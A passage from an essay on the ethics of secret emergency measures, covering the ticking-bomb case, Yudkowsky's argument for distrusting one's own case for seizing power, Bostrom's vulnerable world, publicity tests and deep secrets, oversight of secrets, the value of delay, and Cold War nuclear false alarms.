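The emergency argument depends less on this debate than one might expect. Many people who make it think the threat is fairly likely, and acting on a 10 per cent chance of extinction doesn't require fanaticism. When the chance is tiny, even a fanatic has to count the tiny chance that the secret measure causes a catastrophe. If p is one in a trillion, secrecy is justified only if it adds less than one in a trillion to the risk of a comparable disaster, even if it would work perfectly. Fanaticism supports acting only if the measure's own dangers are capped and the threat's are not.

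An actor who ignores small probabilities may be tempted to ignore only the small risks of their own plan. If a 1 per cent chance that the threat is real is large enough to act on, a 1 per cent chance that the plan causes the same disaster should also count.

### The ticking bomb

The best-known defence of extreme measures in an emergency assumes that there are no such uncertainties. In it, a terrorist has hidden a bomb in a city, the police have caught him, and only torture will make him reveal where it is in time. Most people who hear this conclude that the police may torture him, or at least find it hard to deny.

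In the story, p is 1 because the bomb exists, and qₛ is 1 because torture will find it. The value of qₒ is 0 because nothing else will work, and rₛ is 0 because the torture has no wider consequences. The inequality becomes 1 > 0. This certainty makes torture seem justified at least as much as the high stakes do. If the stakes were a tenth as high and the certainty were the same, most people would probably give the same answer.

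Henry Shue, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of war, discussed a version with a nuclear device in Paris in his essay *Torture* (1978). He saw no way to deny that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like that one, but he warned against drawing conclusions about ordinary cases from such an artificial one. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), he argued that the example is misleading because it assumes that the police have the right man, that the suspect will talk promptly and truthfully, and that the case is a rare exception that will not spread. The example also leaves out the institution that makes torture possible by training torturers and keeping them available.

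David Luban, a legal philosopher, makes a similar criticism in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005). Real interrogators know that there may be a plot and that their prisoner may know something about it. If he says nothing, they can't tell whether he is resisting or ignorant, so they don't know whether to stop or to hurt him more. In 1995, the Philippine police tortured Abdul Hakim Murad, who was involved in a plot to blow up American airliners. People often cite the case as a success for torture, but Luban points out that the police tortured Murad for weeks before they knew of any such plot.

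A defender of the example can reply that some real cases come close to it. In Frankfurt in 2002, the police held a man who they correctly believed had kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy. A senior officer ordered a subordinate to threaten the man with severe pain, and he quickly told them where the boy was. But the boy was already dead. The threat could have helped only if he was still alive, which the police had wrongly believed and had no way of checking.

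The thought experiment can legitimately be used to test whether someone's objection to torture is absolute, and Shue's answer shows that his was not in 1978. It can't show that an actual official should use torture, because the official has to guess at every quantity that the thought experiment specifies.

### Distrusting one's own conclusion

An actor who accepts all this may still believe that the present case is one of the rare exceptions. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer best known for his warnings about AI, argues in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that this belief is poor evidence. He suggests that evolution shaped people to seek power while sincerely believing that they seek it for everyone's benefit. A revolutionary thinks he will rule better than the corrupt men he replaces, and then becomes corrupt. If human brains are "corrupted hardware" in this way, a person's feeling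 that it would be right to seize power is weak evidence that it is right. Yudkowsky therefore proposes the paradoxical-sounding rule that, for the good of the tribe, people should not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe.

Suppose 1,000 people are each tempted to break the rule, and breaking it would really be best in 10 of those cases. Suppose also that 9 of those 10 people recognise this, while a tenth of the other 990, or 99 people, wrongly believe their case is an exception. Then 108 people are convinced that they should break the rule. All of them may feel equally sure, but only 9, about 8 per cent, are right.

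The conclusion depends on the rate of false alarms, which Yudkowsky doesn't measure. His evolutionary story is plausible but speculative. The argument can do without it, because consequences are hard to predict even for someone with pure motives, as one reader objected in the comments. Another reader asked what happens when the stakes become astronomically large, and was told that avoiding reliance on a possibly corrupt judgement then matters even more. But wrongly keeping a rule also does more harm when more lives are at risk. Higher stakes are a reason to have the judgement checked, but they don't show which way it is wrong.

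The obvious objection is that the rule would also forbid justified exceptions. Yudkowsky discusses a hard case in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008). In 1944 the Norwegian saboteur Knut Haukelid and three others boarded a ferry carrying heavy water, which the German nuclear programme needed. A watchman found them, believed they were running from the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid considered warning him but decided this might endanger the mission. The ferry sank, killing eighteen people. Yudkowsky notes that Germany very probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but says he "can't say a word against" what Haukelid did. He also doubts that any ethical rule should bind people regardless of what they know.

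So Yudkowsky's rule is a strong presumption with exceptions, and it is hard to make an exception for Haukelid without making one for everyone who feels they are in his position. His case is easier to distinguish because he gained no power by sinking the ferry and was not the only judge of whether to do it. The saboteurs had radioed their doubts about the operation to London, which told them to go ahead. A company or ministry that decides on its own to conceal a programme, and will control whatever the programme produces, is much closer to the person Yudkowsky had in mind.

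Yudkowsky objects that redoing the calculation with an allowance for bias relies on the same brain that did the first one. He adds that people who bring him such calculations always want to relax their ethics, never to tighten them. This is anecdotal, but it suggests a useful check. If corrections for bias always favour what the actor already wanted to do, they probably remove little of the bias.

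The blogger Scott Alexander offers a second reason for firm rules in *What Deontological Bars?*, using the example of assassinating an elected leader. He argues that the would-be assassin is probably wrong about the consequences. But even one who is right should hold back, because far more people believe they can foresee such things than can, and the only stable arrangement is for all of them to refuse. Alexander admits that the principle is hard to state. "Act as everyone should act", for example, would require Ukraine to abolish its army. He allows an exception when a norm has broken down so badly that keeping it means losing to enemies who don't, but worries that people eager to break a norm will always find signs that it has broken down. A participant in the discussion of *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs* goes further, saying that a rule has to apply even to people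 who think it gives the wrong answer, because otherwise it would restrain only those who already agreed with it.

### The vulnerable world

Most of the objections so far depend on existing institutions being able to cope, or at least on an open alternative having some chance of working. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a world in which existing institutions can't cope. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Nearly all the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

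His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in 1933 and wants to keep it secret. Few colleagues will stop publishing unless he explains the danger, but explaining it would spread the dangerous knowledge. A government ban on nuclear physics would leave thousands of idle physicists guessing at the reason, and scientists abroad would find the answer anyway, so secrecy could only delay the disaster.

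Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no global authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

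Bostrom then considers milder remedies. Censorship fails once others rediscover the secret. Controls on materials fail if the materials are everywhere. Deterrence fails against people who would destroy a city even if they were certain to be caught. He thinks more than one person in a million may be like this, or over 8,000 people worldwide. Halving their number would reduce the danger by far less than half, because a few people with a powerful enough technology could still cause a catastrophe.

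The remaining measures are policing that intercepts nearly every attempt and a global authority that can make every state take part. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the feeds, and officers would check them. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The authorities would have to build it in advance, since a dangerous discovery might give them only days or hours of warning.

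This argument is stronger than the usual claim of emergency because Bostrom explains in detail why the alternatives would fail. That gives us a reason to think qₒ is close to zero for some threats, but he writes much less about r. He says "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of such powers, partly because they are well known, and claims to offer only one reason in their favour, not a verdict. He mentions that a world government in the hands of a harmful ideology could permanently end political progress. That would be a disaster comparable to the loss of 15 per cent of humanity, and arguably worse, because the survivors of such a loss could recover.

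Bostrom replies that a careful surveillance project, begun in calm times, might prevent a more dangerous one that frightened governments would build in a crisis. Its designers could require several independent bodies to consent before anyone used it. This is a reasonable argument for preparing early but a weak one for preparing secretly, because calm times give the public a chance to debate the safeguards. Bostrom does accept that the hypothesis is consistent with one dominant superpower imposing the solution by itself, but the hypothesis doesn't show that such a power would give up control when the danger had passed.

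The economist Robin Hanson disputes the premise that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. That is a fair challenge to people who claim such a trend, but Bostrom's paper doesn't depend on one, because a single discovery could end a reassuring trend overnight, as it does in the story about Szilard.

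Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, and he has the stronger argument here. In the imaginary case of a bomb made of glass and metal, as in the ticking bomb scenario, the reader knows from the start that the danger is real. A government deciding whether to put a camera on every citizen would know only that some future invention might be that dangerous, and it would have to live with the cameras even if the invention never came.

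## What may be kept secret, and from whom?

Whether the extra protection of secrecy is worth the extra danger depends largely on what officials hide and from whom. A general can claim that secrecy was necessary whether he hid the date of an attack from the enemy or a war from parliament, but only in the second case did he hide something from the people whose job is to supervise him.

### What the best reasons cover

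Surprise is the simplest reason for secrecy. If kidnappers learn that soldiers are coming, they will move the hostages or kill them. The need to protect sources lasts longer, because a government that reveals how it learned about one attack may lose its means of learning about the next. In *Deep Secrecy*, a study of how state secrets differ, Pozen (2010) includes both among the arguments for secrecy. He adds that officials may speak more frankly in private, and that governments hold personal information they should not publish.

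In a 2011 paper, Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is an obvious example. Even a general idea can be dangerous, as in his later story about Szilard and the easily made bomb. Drawing attention to information that is already available can also be dangerous. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

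Preserving surprise, protecting sources and containing information hazards are reasons to keep a particular fact from people who would misuse it. A judge or a member of a legislative committee usually isn't one of those people, and often doesn't need to know the dangerous fact. For example, a committee can decide whether a laboratory should work on a virus without reading the virus's genetic sequence. Each extra person who knows a secret might leak it, so it makes sense to inform only a few overseers and choose them carefully, but some should still be informed.

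Officials can extend these reasons even to facts that look harmless, by arguing that intelligence analysts can combine such facts to learn something important. Pozen grants that this sometimes happens, but objects that the argument sets no clear limit on what may be hidden. Such secrecy also deprives citizens and allies of facts they might have pieced together to learn that a policy was failing.

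The argument that ministers need privacy to speak frankly can expand in the same way. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska, 2022) describes how the British government vetoed the release of cabinet minutes from March 2003 about military action in Iraq. The attorney general argued that ministers must be able to challenge each other in private, especially on the most sensitive questions. The Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, replied that the most significant cabinet meetings would always count as exceptional, so if ministers vetoed most such releases, the public would have to wait thirty years to learn about those meetings.

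### The publicity test

Immanuel Kant proposed a general test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Actions that affect other people's rights are wrong, he wrote, "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", where a maxim is the principle on which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) stresses that the test is hypothetical, so nobody has to publish anything, and only negative, so a principle that passes may still be unjust.

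Kant's example is a large state whose territory is split by a smaller one. The large state would like to annex its neighbour, but if it announced the principle that large states may do this, small states would unite against it and other powers would intervene. Kant takes this as a sign that the principle is unjust. But a state strong enough to ignore all opposition could announce the same principle and annex its neighbour anyway, so if the test is whether a plan can still succeed once announced, tyrants can pass it most easily.

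Whether a principle passes Kant's publicity test also depends on how specific its wording is. If the police announce that they will raid a mafia hideout on Tuesday, the mafiosi will leave beforehand, yet the raid is not unjust. If the police announce only that they sometimes conduct surprise raids, the principle passes. But an official can make almost anything pass by wording the principle broadly enough, for example by saying that the state may do whatever protects the nation. Kant doesn't explain how broad the wording may be.

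The legal philosopher David Luban suggests asking, when publicity would defeat a plan, whether the people who would defeat it have morally good grounds for doing so. Small states have good grounds for resisting annexation, but mafiosi have none for escaping arrest. By that standard, secrecy is hardest to justify when it is meant to keep voters or courts from blocking a measure, because their objections may be sound.

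Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, wanted actual publicity. He called secrecy an "instrument of conspiracy" and thought a legislature should normally publish its proceedings. He accepted exceptions where publicity would help an enemy, needlessly hurt innocent people or punish the guilty too severely. He also generally favoured secret ballots, because powerful people could pressure voters in open ones. Bentham's approach depends more on predicting consequences than Kant's does, but it lets other people judge what officials do, whereas an official can apply Kant's test alone and decide that he has passed.

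Actual publicity would still ruin the police raid. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that some democratic policies work only in secret, but citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they don't know about. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* quotes him as saying that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on the same democratic values as the reasons against it. He proposes keeping the content of a policy secret while publicly debating whether secrecy is justified and in what form. He calls this "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". A town council, for example, can openly decide that its police may use unmarked cars without publishing their number plates.

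Thompson's repair also helps with Kant's problem of wording, because citizens can refuse to approve a rule that is too vague, but it doesn't remove the problem. During the Second World War, the American public knew that the government was keeping military secrets and broadly approved. Pozen argues that this didn't prepare anyone for the news that the government was conducting radiation experiments on people. Approval of secrecy in general is weak evidence of consent to something that nobody who approved had imagined.

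### Shallow and deep secrets

Gutmann and Thompson's *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) calls a secret shallow if citizens know it exists but not what it contains, and deep if they don't know it exists. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had introduced the distinction in 1988 for disputes between private parties. An employee who knows her boss held a meeting about her can ask what he said, but she can't ask about a meeting she has never heard of.

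The US Supreme Court's private conferences are a shallow secret because everyone knows that the justices meet to discuss cases, even though nobody outside hears what they say. The Bush administration's Terrorist Surveillance Program, which intercepted some Americans' international communications without warrants, was a deep secret until the *New York Times* revealed it in 2005. Before then, citizens had no reason to ask why the government was bypassing the court that normally approved such surveillance. Unredacted's *What is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that people can hardly use freedom of information law to request records they don't know exist.

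Pozen treats the depth of a secret as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of it, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. His example is an imaginary CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know of it, they are likely to share an outlook. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers would barely increase the number of people who know, but it might stop the plot, because the lawyers' main duty is to enforce the law, which forbids assassination. Telling the whole country the day after the killing would do little to reduce the secret's depth, because nobody could influence the decision by then.

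Most arguments for secrecy do not support deep secrecy. To speak frankly, officials need to keep what they said secret, but they can usually admit that they met. Privacy requires the government to protect people's files, but it also gives people a reason to want the rules for collecting those files to be public. Surprise is a more difficult case, and Thompson concedes that some policies "require obscurity" because even a general announcement would ruin them. In the assassination example, any hint of a covert operation would alert the target.

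In another of Pozen's examples, closer to an emergency, American health officials discover an unknown virus in one part of the country and don't yet know how dangerous it is or how it spreads. They say nothing at first, to avoid panic and to protect the infected from stigma. Their silence will look wise if the virus turns out to be harmless, but it denies people the chance to take precautions. Pozen asks why the officials should decide that preventing panic matters more. Their expertise in viruses doesn't settle how much risk other people should run without knowing it.

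Deep secrets also tend to come out more abruptly. An official can complain about a shallow secret to many colleagues without giving it away, but one who dislikes a deep secret may have nobody to tell except a journalist. Pozen thinks this is roughly what happened with the surveillance programme, which Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, exposed by telephoning the *New York Times*.

Some secrets fall between deep and shallow. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response after a ship that the CIA used to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The document may be a deep secret, but the practice of refusing is public, so citizens can debate when agencies should be allowed to do it. A shallow secret can also hide a crime, a problem that Condon, a legal scholar, thinks others have neglected. The public may know that an agency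 is withholding photographs of prisoners without knowing that they show abuse. Outsiders can then demand the photographs, but someone still needs the power to make the agency produce them.

### Secret morality

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that it can be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly, so a right action need not rest on a principle that the person acting could defend in public. Suppose a particular lie does more good than harm. If everyone learned that such lies were legitimate, the general feeling against lying would weaken and people would tell many harmful lies. Secrecy prevents this, so it is part of what makes the lie right.

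Sidgwick thought that universal celibacy, like universal lying, would be a disaster, but that society can openly permit celibacy because the permission doesn't make people want to marry any less. His argument for secrecy therefore covers only actions that would spread if people approved of them. He then extended it to the doctrine itself. The opinion that secrecy can make an action right, he wrote, "should itself be kept comparatively secret". Luban calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism". Thompson would let officials hide a policy if the public could debate the reasons for hiding it, whereas Sidgwick would sometimes hide the reasons too.

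Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in a 2010 paper, *Secrecy in Consequentialism*. They argue that if only consequences matter, and publicity can make them worse, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what would be wrong in public. They think this also explains why people can accept consequentialism and still disapprove of some acts it recommends. A strong feeling against lying, for example, does good even if it condemns an occasional justified lie.

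Bernard Williams, a philosopher and a leading critic of utilitarianism, called such views "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected to an arrangement in which an enlightened few know the real justification for society's rules and it must be hidden from everyone else. The few treat other people's moral convictions as tools for producing good results. Even people who benefit from the arrangement can't ask for its real justification or argue with it. A consequentialist can reply that the arrangement is harmless if the few govern well, but this loss matters to anyone who thinks governments owe their citizens reasons.

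Sidgwick's argument also has a practical weakness in an emergency, because it depends on secret exceptions staying rare. An official who makes one can't tell how many others are doing the same, because they are hiding it too. If each of a hundred agencies decides that its own deception is a harmless exception, the result may be the general dishonesty that Sidgwick wanted to avoid. Sidgwick admitted that in a society made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify a lie while conceding that others in the same position shouldn't tell it. An official who relies on his doctrine therefore has to believe that he is wiser than most people, and he can't ask them whether he is right without revealing the secret.

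### Sagar's dilemma

Even if everyone agrees that only particular facts should be secret, someone has to decide which ones. Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance?*, argues that letting officials decide gives them control over the information others need to check them. He imagines Peacestan, whose government says that neighbouring Warstan may invade and that only a curfew can meet the threat. Citizens ask how likely an attack is and how a curfew would help. The government replies that answering would expose its sources and plans. Then news reports, citing intelligence, say that Warstan has been buying industrial chemicals and gas masks, and people stop objecting to the curfew.

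Peacestan's government has judged both how serious the threat is and how much harm publishing the evidence would do. Because it alone decides what to publish, only the government and the people it chooses to tell can have an informed opinion about the threat. Citizens who suspect officials of exaggerating need to see the evidence, but those same officials decide whether they can.

This makes any calculation of costs and benefits easy to manipulate. In Sagar's example, if officials tell people that it is 120 degrees Fahrenheit outside, some will value their freedom enough to go out anyway. If the officials falsely say it is 250 degrees, almost everyone will stay indoors, however much they value freedom and however well they reason.

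The usual remedy is to show the evidence to a legislative committee behind closed doors. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed giving opposition parties a majority on such committees during an emergency, with immediate access to all documents. Sagar doubts that this would be enough. Legislators tend to defer to the executive in a crisis, and the heads of the security agencies, who probably owe their jobs to the chief executive, may mislead the committee. A committee controlled by the executive's party may also cover up abuses, and one controlled by a rival party may punish officials for decisions that were embarrassing but necessary. The public can't tell which is happening, because the committee works in secret.

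Judges are less partisan but often doubt their own competence in matters of security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld a claim of military secrecy without looking at the documents. Sagar also notes that the special court that approves surveillance inside the United States had apparently refused only one of more than 10,000 applications until shortly before 2002. The government may have submitted only strong applications, or the judges may have been careless. Because the court met in secret and heard only the government's side, outsiders couldn't tell which, and a mistaken approval would have appeared to everyone to have followed due process.

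An inspector or independent regulator can enter an agency and read its files, and an agency that cooperates gives outsiders some evidence that it is honest. Pozen is fairly hopeful about overseers inside government, because they have different duties from the people they watch. But citizens must then trust the regulator instead of the agency because, as Sagar points out, the regulator must still decide in secret whether a measure was reasonable, which is often a political question.

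Leaks get around the gatekeeper. But an anonymous leaker can choose documents that support his own side, and nobody can question him about the rest. A whistleblower who acts openly, as Daniel Ellsberg eventually did over the Pentagon Papers, risks prosecution. Sagar thinks that democracies can't simply legalise whistleblowing on national security, because any official could then overrule a decision to keep something secret. Leaks are also a bad remedy when the secret is an information hazard. Publishing a weapon's design to prove that a laboratory was acting recklessly would do the damage that the laboratory's critics feared.

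Later governments may open the files, but they may also keep them closed to protect the state's reputation or because they worry that their own successors will do the same to them. Sagar warns that citizens can't solve the problem by disbelieving everything based on secret evidence, since they have no better estimates of their own. He suggests that a body of qualified people, chosen by lot, review past decisions. It could issue praise and blame but impose no penalties, so parties would have less reason to capture it. This body would provide only half of accountability as defined here, and its review would come after the harm had happened.

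Sagar shows that somebody will always have discretion over secrets, but he accepts that some arrangements limit abuse better than others. Different overseers at least have different weaknesses. An official overseen by a judge, an inspector with access to the original files, and a committee that includes his political opponents would have to mislead all three. If the threat is real, he has little reason to object to any of them seeing the evidence, provided they can keep it secret and decide in time.

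### Authority and vindication

Many defenders of state secrecy treat it as an exception to democracy (Mokrosinska 2018). The philosopher David McCabe goes further, saying in a profile by Colgate University, where he teaches, that there are reasons to see government secrecy as "a reasonable extension" of democratic ideals. Citizens can entrust leaders with a goal such as national security without approving every step. McCabe thinks officials may keep a hostage rescue mission secret if it needs to be, and may even lie about it if asked.

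Under McCabe's strict limits, officials may not deceive citizens for personal gain, to hide conduct that violates the nation's image of itself, or because they fear that citizens would object. They also may not frighten people into adopting a goal they would otherwise reject. McCabe worries, too, that citizens may enjoy the benefits of wrongdoing while avoiding responsibility for it. His limits are sensible, but they depend heavily on officials' motives, which secrecy tends to conceal. Officials who fear public opposition will say they are acting out of fear of the enemy, and they may believe this themselves.

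Mokrosinska (2022) argues that necessity gives a government no authority to act in secret. A government with authority can give reasons for its powers in advance, and those reasons also limit the powers. Necessity can't provide such reasons, she says, because nobody can list every emergency beforehand. If a rule allows exceptions above some threshold of danger, officials facing a new threat can always claim that the threshold should be lower. She makes the same objection to Thompson, arguing that letting citizens debate whether secrecy is necessary doesn't help if necessity is the wrong kind of reason.

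She allows that an act without authority may later be "vindicated", a term she takes from the political philosopher David Owen. A vindicated act remains unjustified, but in hindsight the community does not regret it, all things considered. The journalist Gabriel Schoenfeld has argued that the secrecy of the Manhattan Project was legitimate because self-preservation is a democracy's most basic task. On Mokrosinska's view, he could show at most that the project was vindicated.

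She infers too quickly that authority is absent because a complete list is impossible. A legislature can authorise a particular body to keep certain kinds of secrets for a limited time without defining every emergency in advance. Mokrosinska accepts something similar. She argues that a secret decision can have authority because of who made it, just as a law can bind people who haven't read it, as long as the decision respects basic rights and remains open to democratic oversight. Oversight requires citizens to know that a secret exists, so only shallow secrets can qualify. In practice, her position is quite close to Thompson's. The difference matters most to an official who thinks necessity alone is enough, a claim Thompson would also reject.

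McCabe and Mokrosinska would probably agree about many rescue missions, since citizens know that their armed forces carry them out. The secret prisons that the CIA ran in Poland between 2002 and 2004 are a harder case. According to the Blog of the APA (2026), Polish leaders saw the American alliance as protection against Russia and considered their cooperation necessary for national security. Citizens shared the goal of security, so entrusted authority might seem to cover the prisons. McCabe's limits would exclude them if the leaders kept quiet because they expected opposition at home. Mokrosinska argues that, whatever the leaders' motives, the policy lacked authority because it was a deep secret and concealed the abuse of prisoners.

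Vindication offers less protection than it may seem to. It partly rewards luck, because a reckless act that ends well is easier to forgive than a careful one that fails. The people who benefited may also feel no regret about the harm to others. And a community can't judge in hindsight an act it has never heard of, so an official who hopes for vindication has to keep honest records and eventually let other people read them. The Polish government long refused to confirm or deny that the CIA prisons had existed. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland had violated the rights of two men held there.

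## Does an emergency leave no time to deliberate?

People who invoke an emergency usually say they have no time to deliberate, and international lawyers have an old test for that claim. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying rebels against British rule. Britain called the raid self-defence. In letters of 1841 and 1842, the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, answered that Britain would have to show a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

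Hardly anyone could pass this test if lawyers took it literally, because an official who has time to ask whether Webster's words apply has time for some deliberation. The British commander called for volunteers and sent them across after dark, so he had some hours to think. *The Merits of the Case* recounts that scholars still disagree about whether the raid qualified. Webster's words make better sense if they mean that an official would lose the chance to act if he deliberated any further.

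According to the legal scholar Marty Lederman, Webster's phrase describes how soon the defender must act, though people often read it as describing an imminent attack. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s “Modern Law of Self-Defence”* adopts Lederman's view. A defender may have to act now even when the attack is not imminent, and the same can be true under Walzer's condition of imminence. If an attack is a year away but the attacker will finish a bomb-proof shelter next week, the last chance to prevent the attack is now.

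Some governments openly base the decision to act on whether they are about to lose their last chance. Australia asks when the "last feasible window of opportunity" to act will close, according to Just Security. The British attorney general endorsed a similar approach in 2017 (Wright, in *Attorney General’s speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*). His list of questions, which the UK Government published, includes whether there will be later opportunities to act effectively with less harm to bystanders. This approach is more sensible than waiting for the first shot, but it is easier to abuse because outsiders can rarely tell whether a last chance is about to pass, while they can often see an army massing. The deadline also depends on the measure being considered. The last chance for an air strike may come this week while a blockade would still work in the spring, so anyone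 who claims that time is running out should specify which measure will soon stop being feasible.

### When waiting pays

An actor should keep checking as long as the harm he can expect to avoid by checking is greater than the loss he can expect from the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that he is about to take a drastic measure and has a 20 per cent chance of being mistaken. A week's review would cut that to 10 per cent, and a mistake would do 0.3 times as much harm as the catastrophe. The review is then worth

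(0.20 − 0.10) × 0.3 = 0.03

or 3 per cent of the catastrophe. Let d be the chance on any given day that the catastrophe strikes, and assume that acting at once would certainly prevent it. The chance that it strikes during the week of review is 1 − (1 − d)⁷, so waiting pays if

1 − (1 − d)⁷ < 0.03

which is true when d is below about 0.43 per cent. At a daily chance of 1 per cent, the week costs 6.8 per cent of the catastrophe and the actor should go ahead. At 0.1 per cent it costs 0.7 per cent and he should wait.

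A daily chance of 0.43 per cent, if it continued, would make the catastrophe about 80 per cent likely within a year. Someone who thinks the catastrophe has an even chance of happening within the year, with the same risk each day, is assuming a daily chance of only 0.19 per cent. On these figures, a week's deliberation is worth the risk even for that person. The size of the catastrophe cancels out, as it does in the comparison of secret and open action.

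The answer changes if the danger has a known date. If an attack is coming on Friday, a review that ends on Saturday is useless, whatever the average daily risk. If the measure may stop being effective long before the catastrophe arrives, d should be the daily chance that it becomes too late to act. Reviews also become less useful as they continue. If a second week would cut the chance of a mistake only from 10 to 8 per cent, waiting again is worthwhile only when d is below about 0.09 per cent, so the rule doesn't justify indefinite study.

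An actor should wait longer before taking an irreversible measure. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that someone who expects to learn more should count lost flexibility as a disadvantage of any step he can't undo. For example, a government that waits can still dam a valley next year, but it can't restore the valley once it is flooded. If the actor in the example could quickly undo a mistaken measure, so that it did 0.05 of the catastrophe's harm instead of 0.3, waiting would be better only when d was below about 0.07 per cent. With a daily chance of 0.2 per cent, he should take the reversible step today and study the irreversible one for a week. The catastrophe may be irreversible too, but its assumed size already includes that.

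### Thinking beforehand

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (Scarry, 2012), the Harvard social theorist Elaine Scarry argues that people can both think and act fast. She says governments have persuaded citizens to give up their share in decisions by claiming that emergencies leave no time for ordinary procedures. "Thinking and emergency action are deeply compatible", she says in an interview introduced by The Rumpus' *Emergency Thinking* (2011). People can do the thinking in advance and practise the result until it becomes a habit. Someone who gives a stranger cardiopulmonary resuscitation acts within seconds, following steps that doctors have spent decades working out. Emergency statutes extend the idea to governments by settling in calm times what an official may do in a crisis.

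Good experimental evidence supports part of this. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest or heavy bleeding. Each team had checklists for half of its crises and worked from memory in the rest. The teams missed 6 per cent of the lifesaving steps with the checklists and 23 per cent without them. A similar manual frees attention for work that needs an expert, such as combining new information and coordinating the team, according to its designers in Stanford Health Care's *Doing It Right When It Matters*.

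But hospitals know what a cardiac arrest looks like because they see so many. A procedure for an unprecedented emergency rests on a guess about what will happen, and if the guess is wrong, rehearsing the procedure can make people act quickly on a mistake. Scarry's argument is therefore strongest for familiar dangers and for the recurring parts of unfamiliar ones, such as whom to call, who must agree and what to check first.

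### Minutes to decide

Nuclear commanders constantly rehearse for an attack that has never happened. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that American satellites of the 1970s gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile attack, but missiles from a submarine near the coast might leave only three to seven minutes.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack from a computer test appeared on the live screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a report passed on by William Odom, a White House aide (Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*). The screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites were working normally and detected none. Officers at the Pentagon and the bomber command noticed such contradictions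 within sixty seconds, and a conference of the command posts ruled the alarm false in less than six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off anyway, though the president was not on board.

Brown concluded that the system was fundamentally sound, but he had an interest in reassuring Carter. The National Security Archive has since drawn attention to evidence that NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the missiles appeared, that an "attack was underway". That is hard to square with Brown's six minutes. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, tells a more frightening story, in which Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and told him that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then 2,200. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He asked for confirmation before calling him, and a minute before he meant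 to call, Odom rang again to say that the other warning systems detected nothing. (The archive dates the call to 9 November, but that alarm seems to have come in mid-morning, so Gates may have had a later one in mind.)

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a faulty chip set off a false alarm of a missile attack by replacing some of the zeros in NORAD's messages with twos. The Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives three reasons why the command posts disbelieved the alarm within minutes. The sensors detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts received different numbers. Officers were also used to false signals. In the eighteen months to the end of June 1980, they held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, none of which was an attack.

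Meanwhile, bomber crews had started their engines. Hart and Goldwater call this prudent, and it fits the delay rule, because it protected the bombers against a real attack and the crews could switch the engines off again. But it may have been riskier than it looked. Journalists asked whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might raise their own, and an American official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

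The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that Soviet radars gave about 15 minutes' warning, and that a new satellite system was meant to extend that to 30. The system's computers reported five American missiles, probably because high clouds over Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that radar operators had detected nothing, and that he distrusted a signal that had passed 28 or 29 checks so easily. He thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even, but he reported a malfunction and waited 23 minutes to find out whether he was right.

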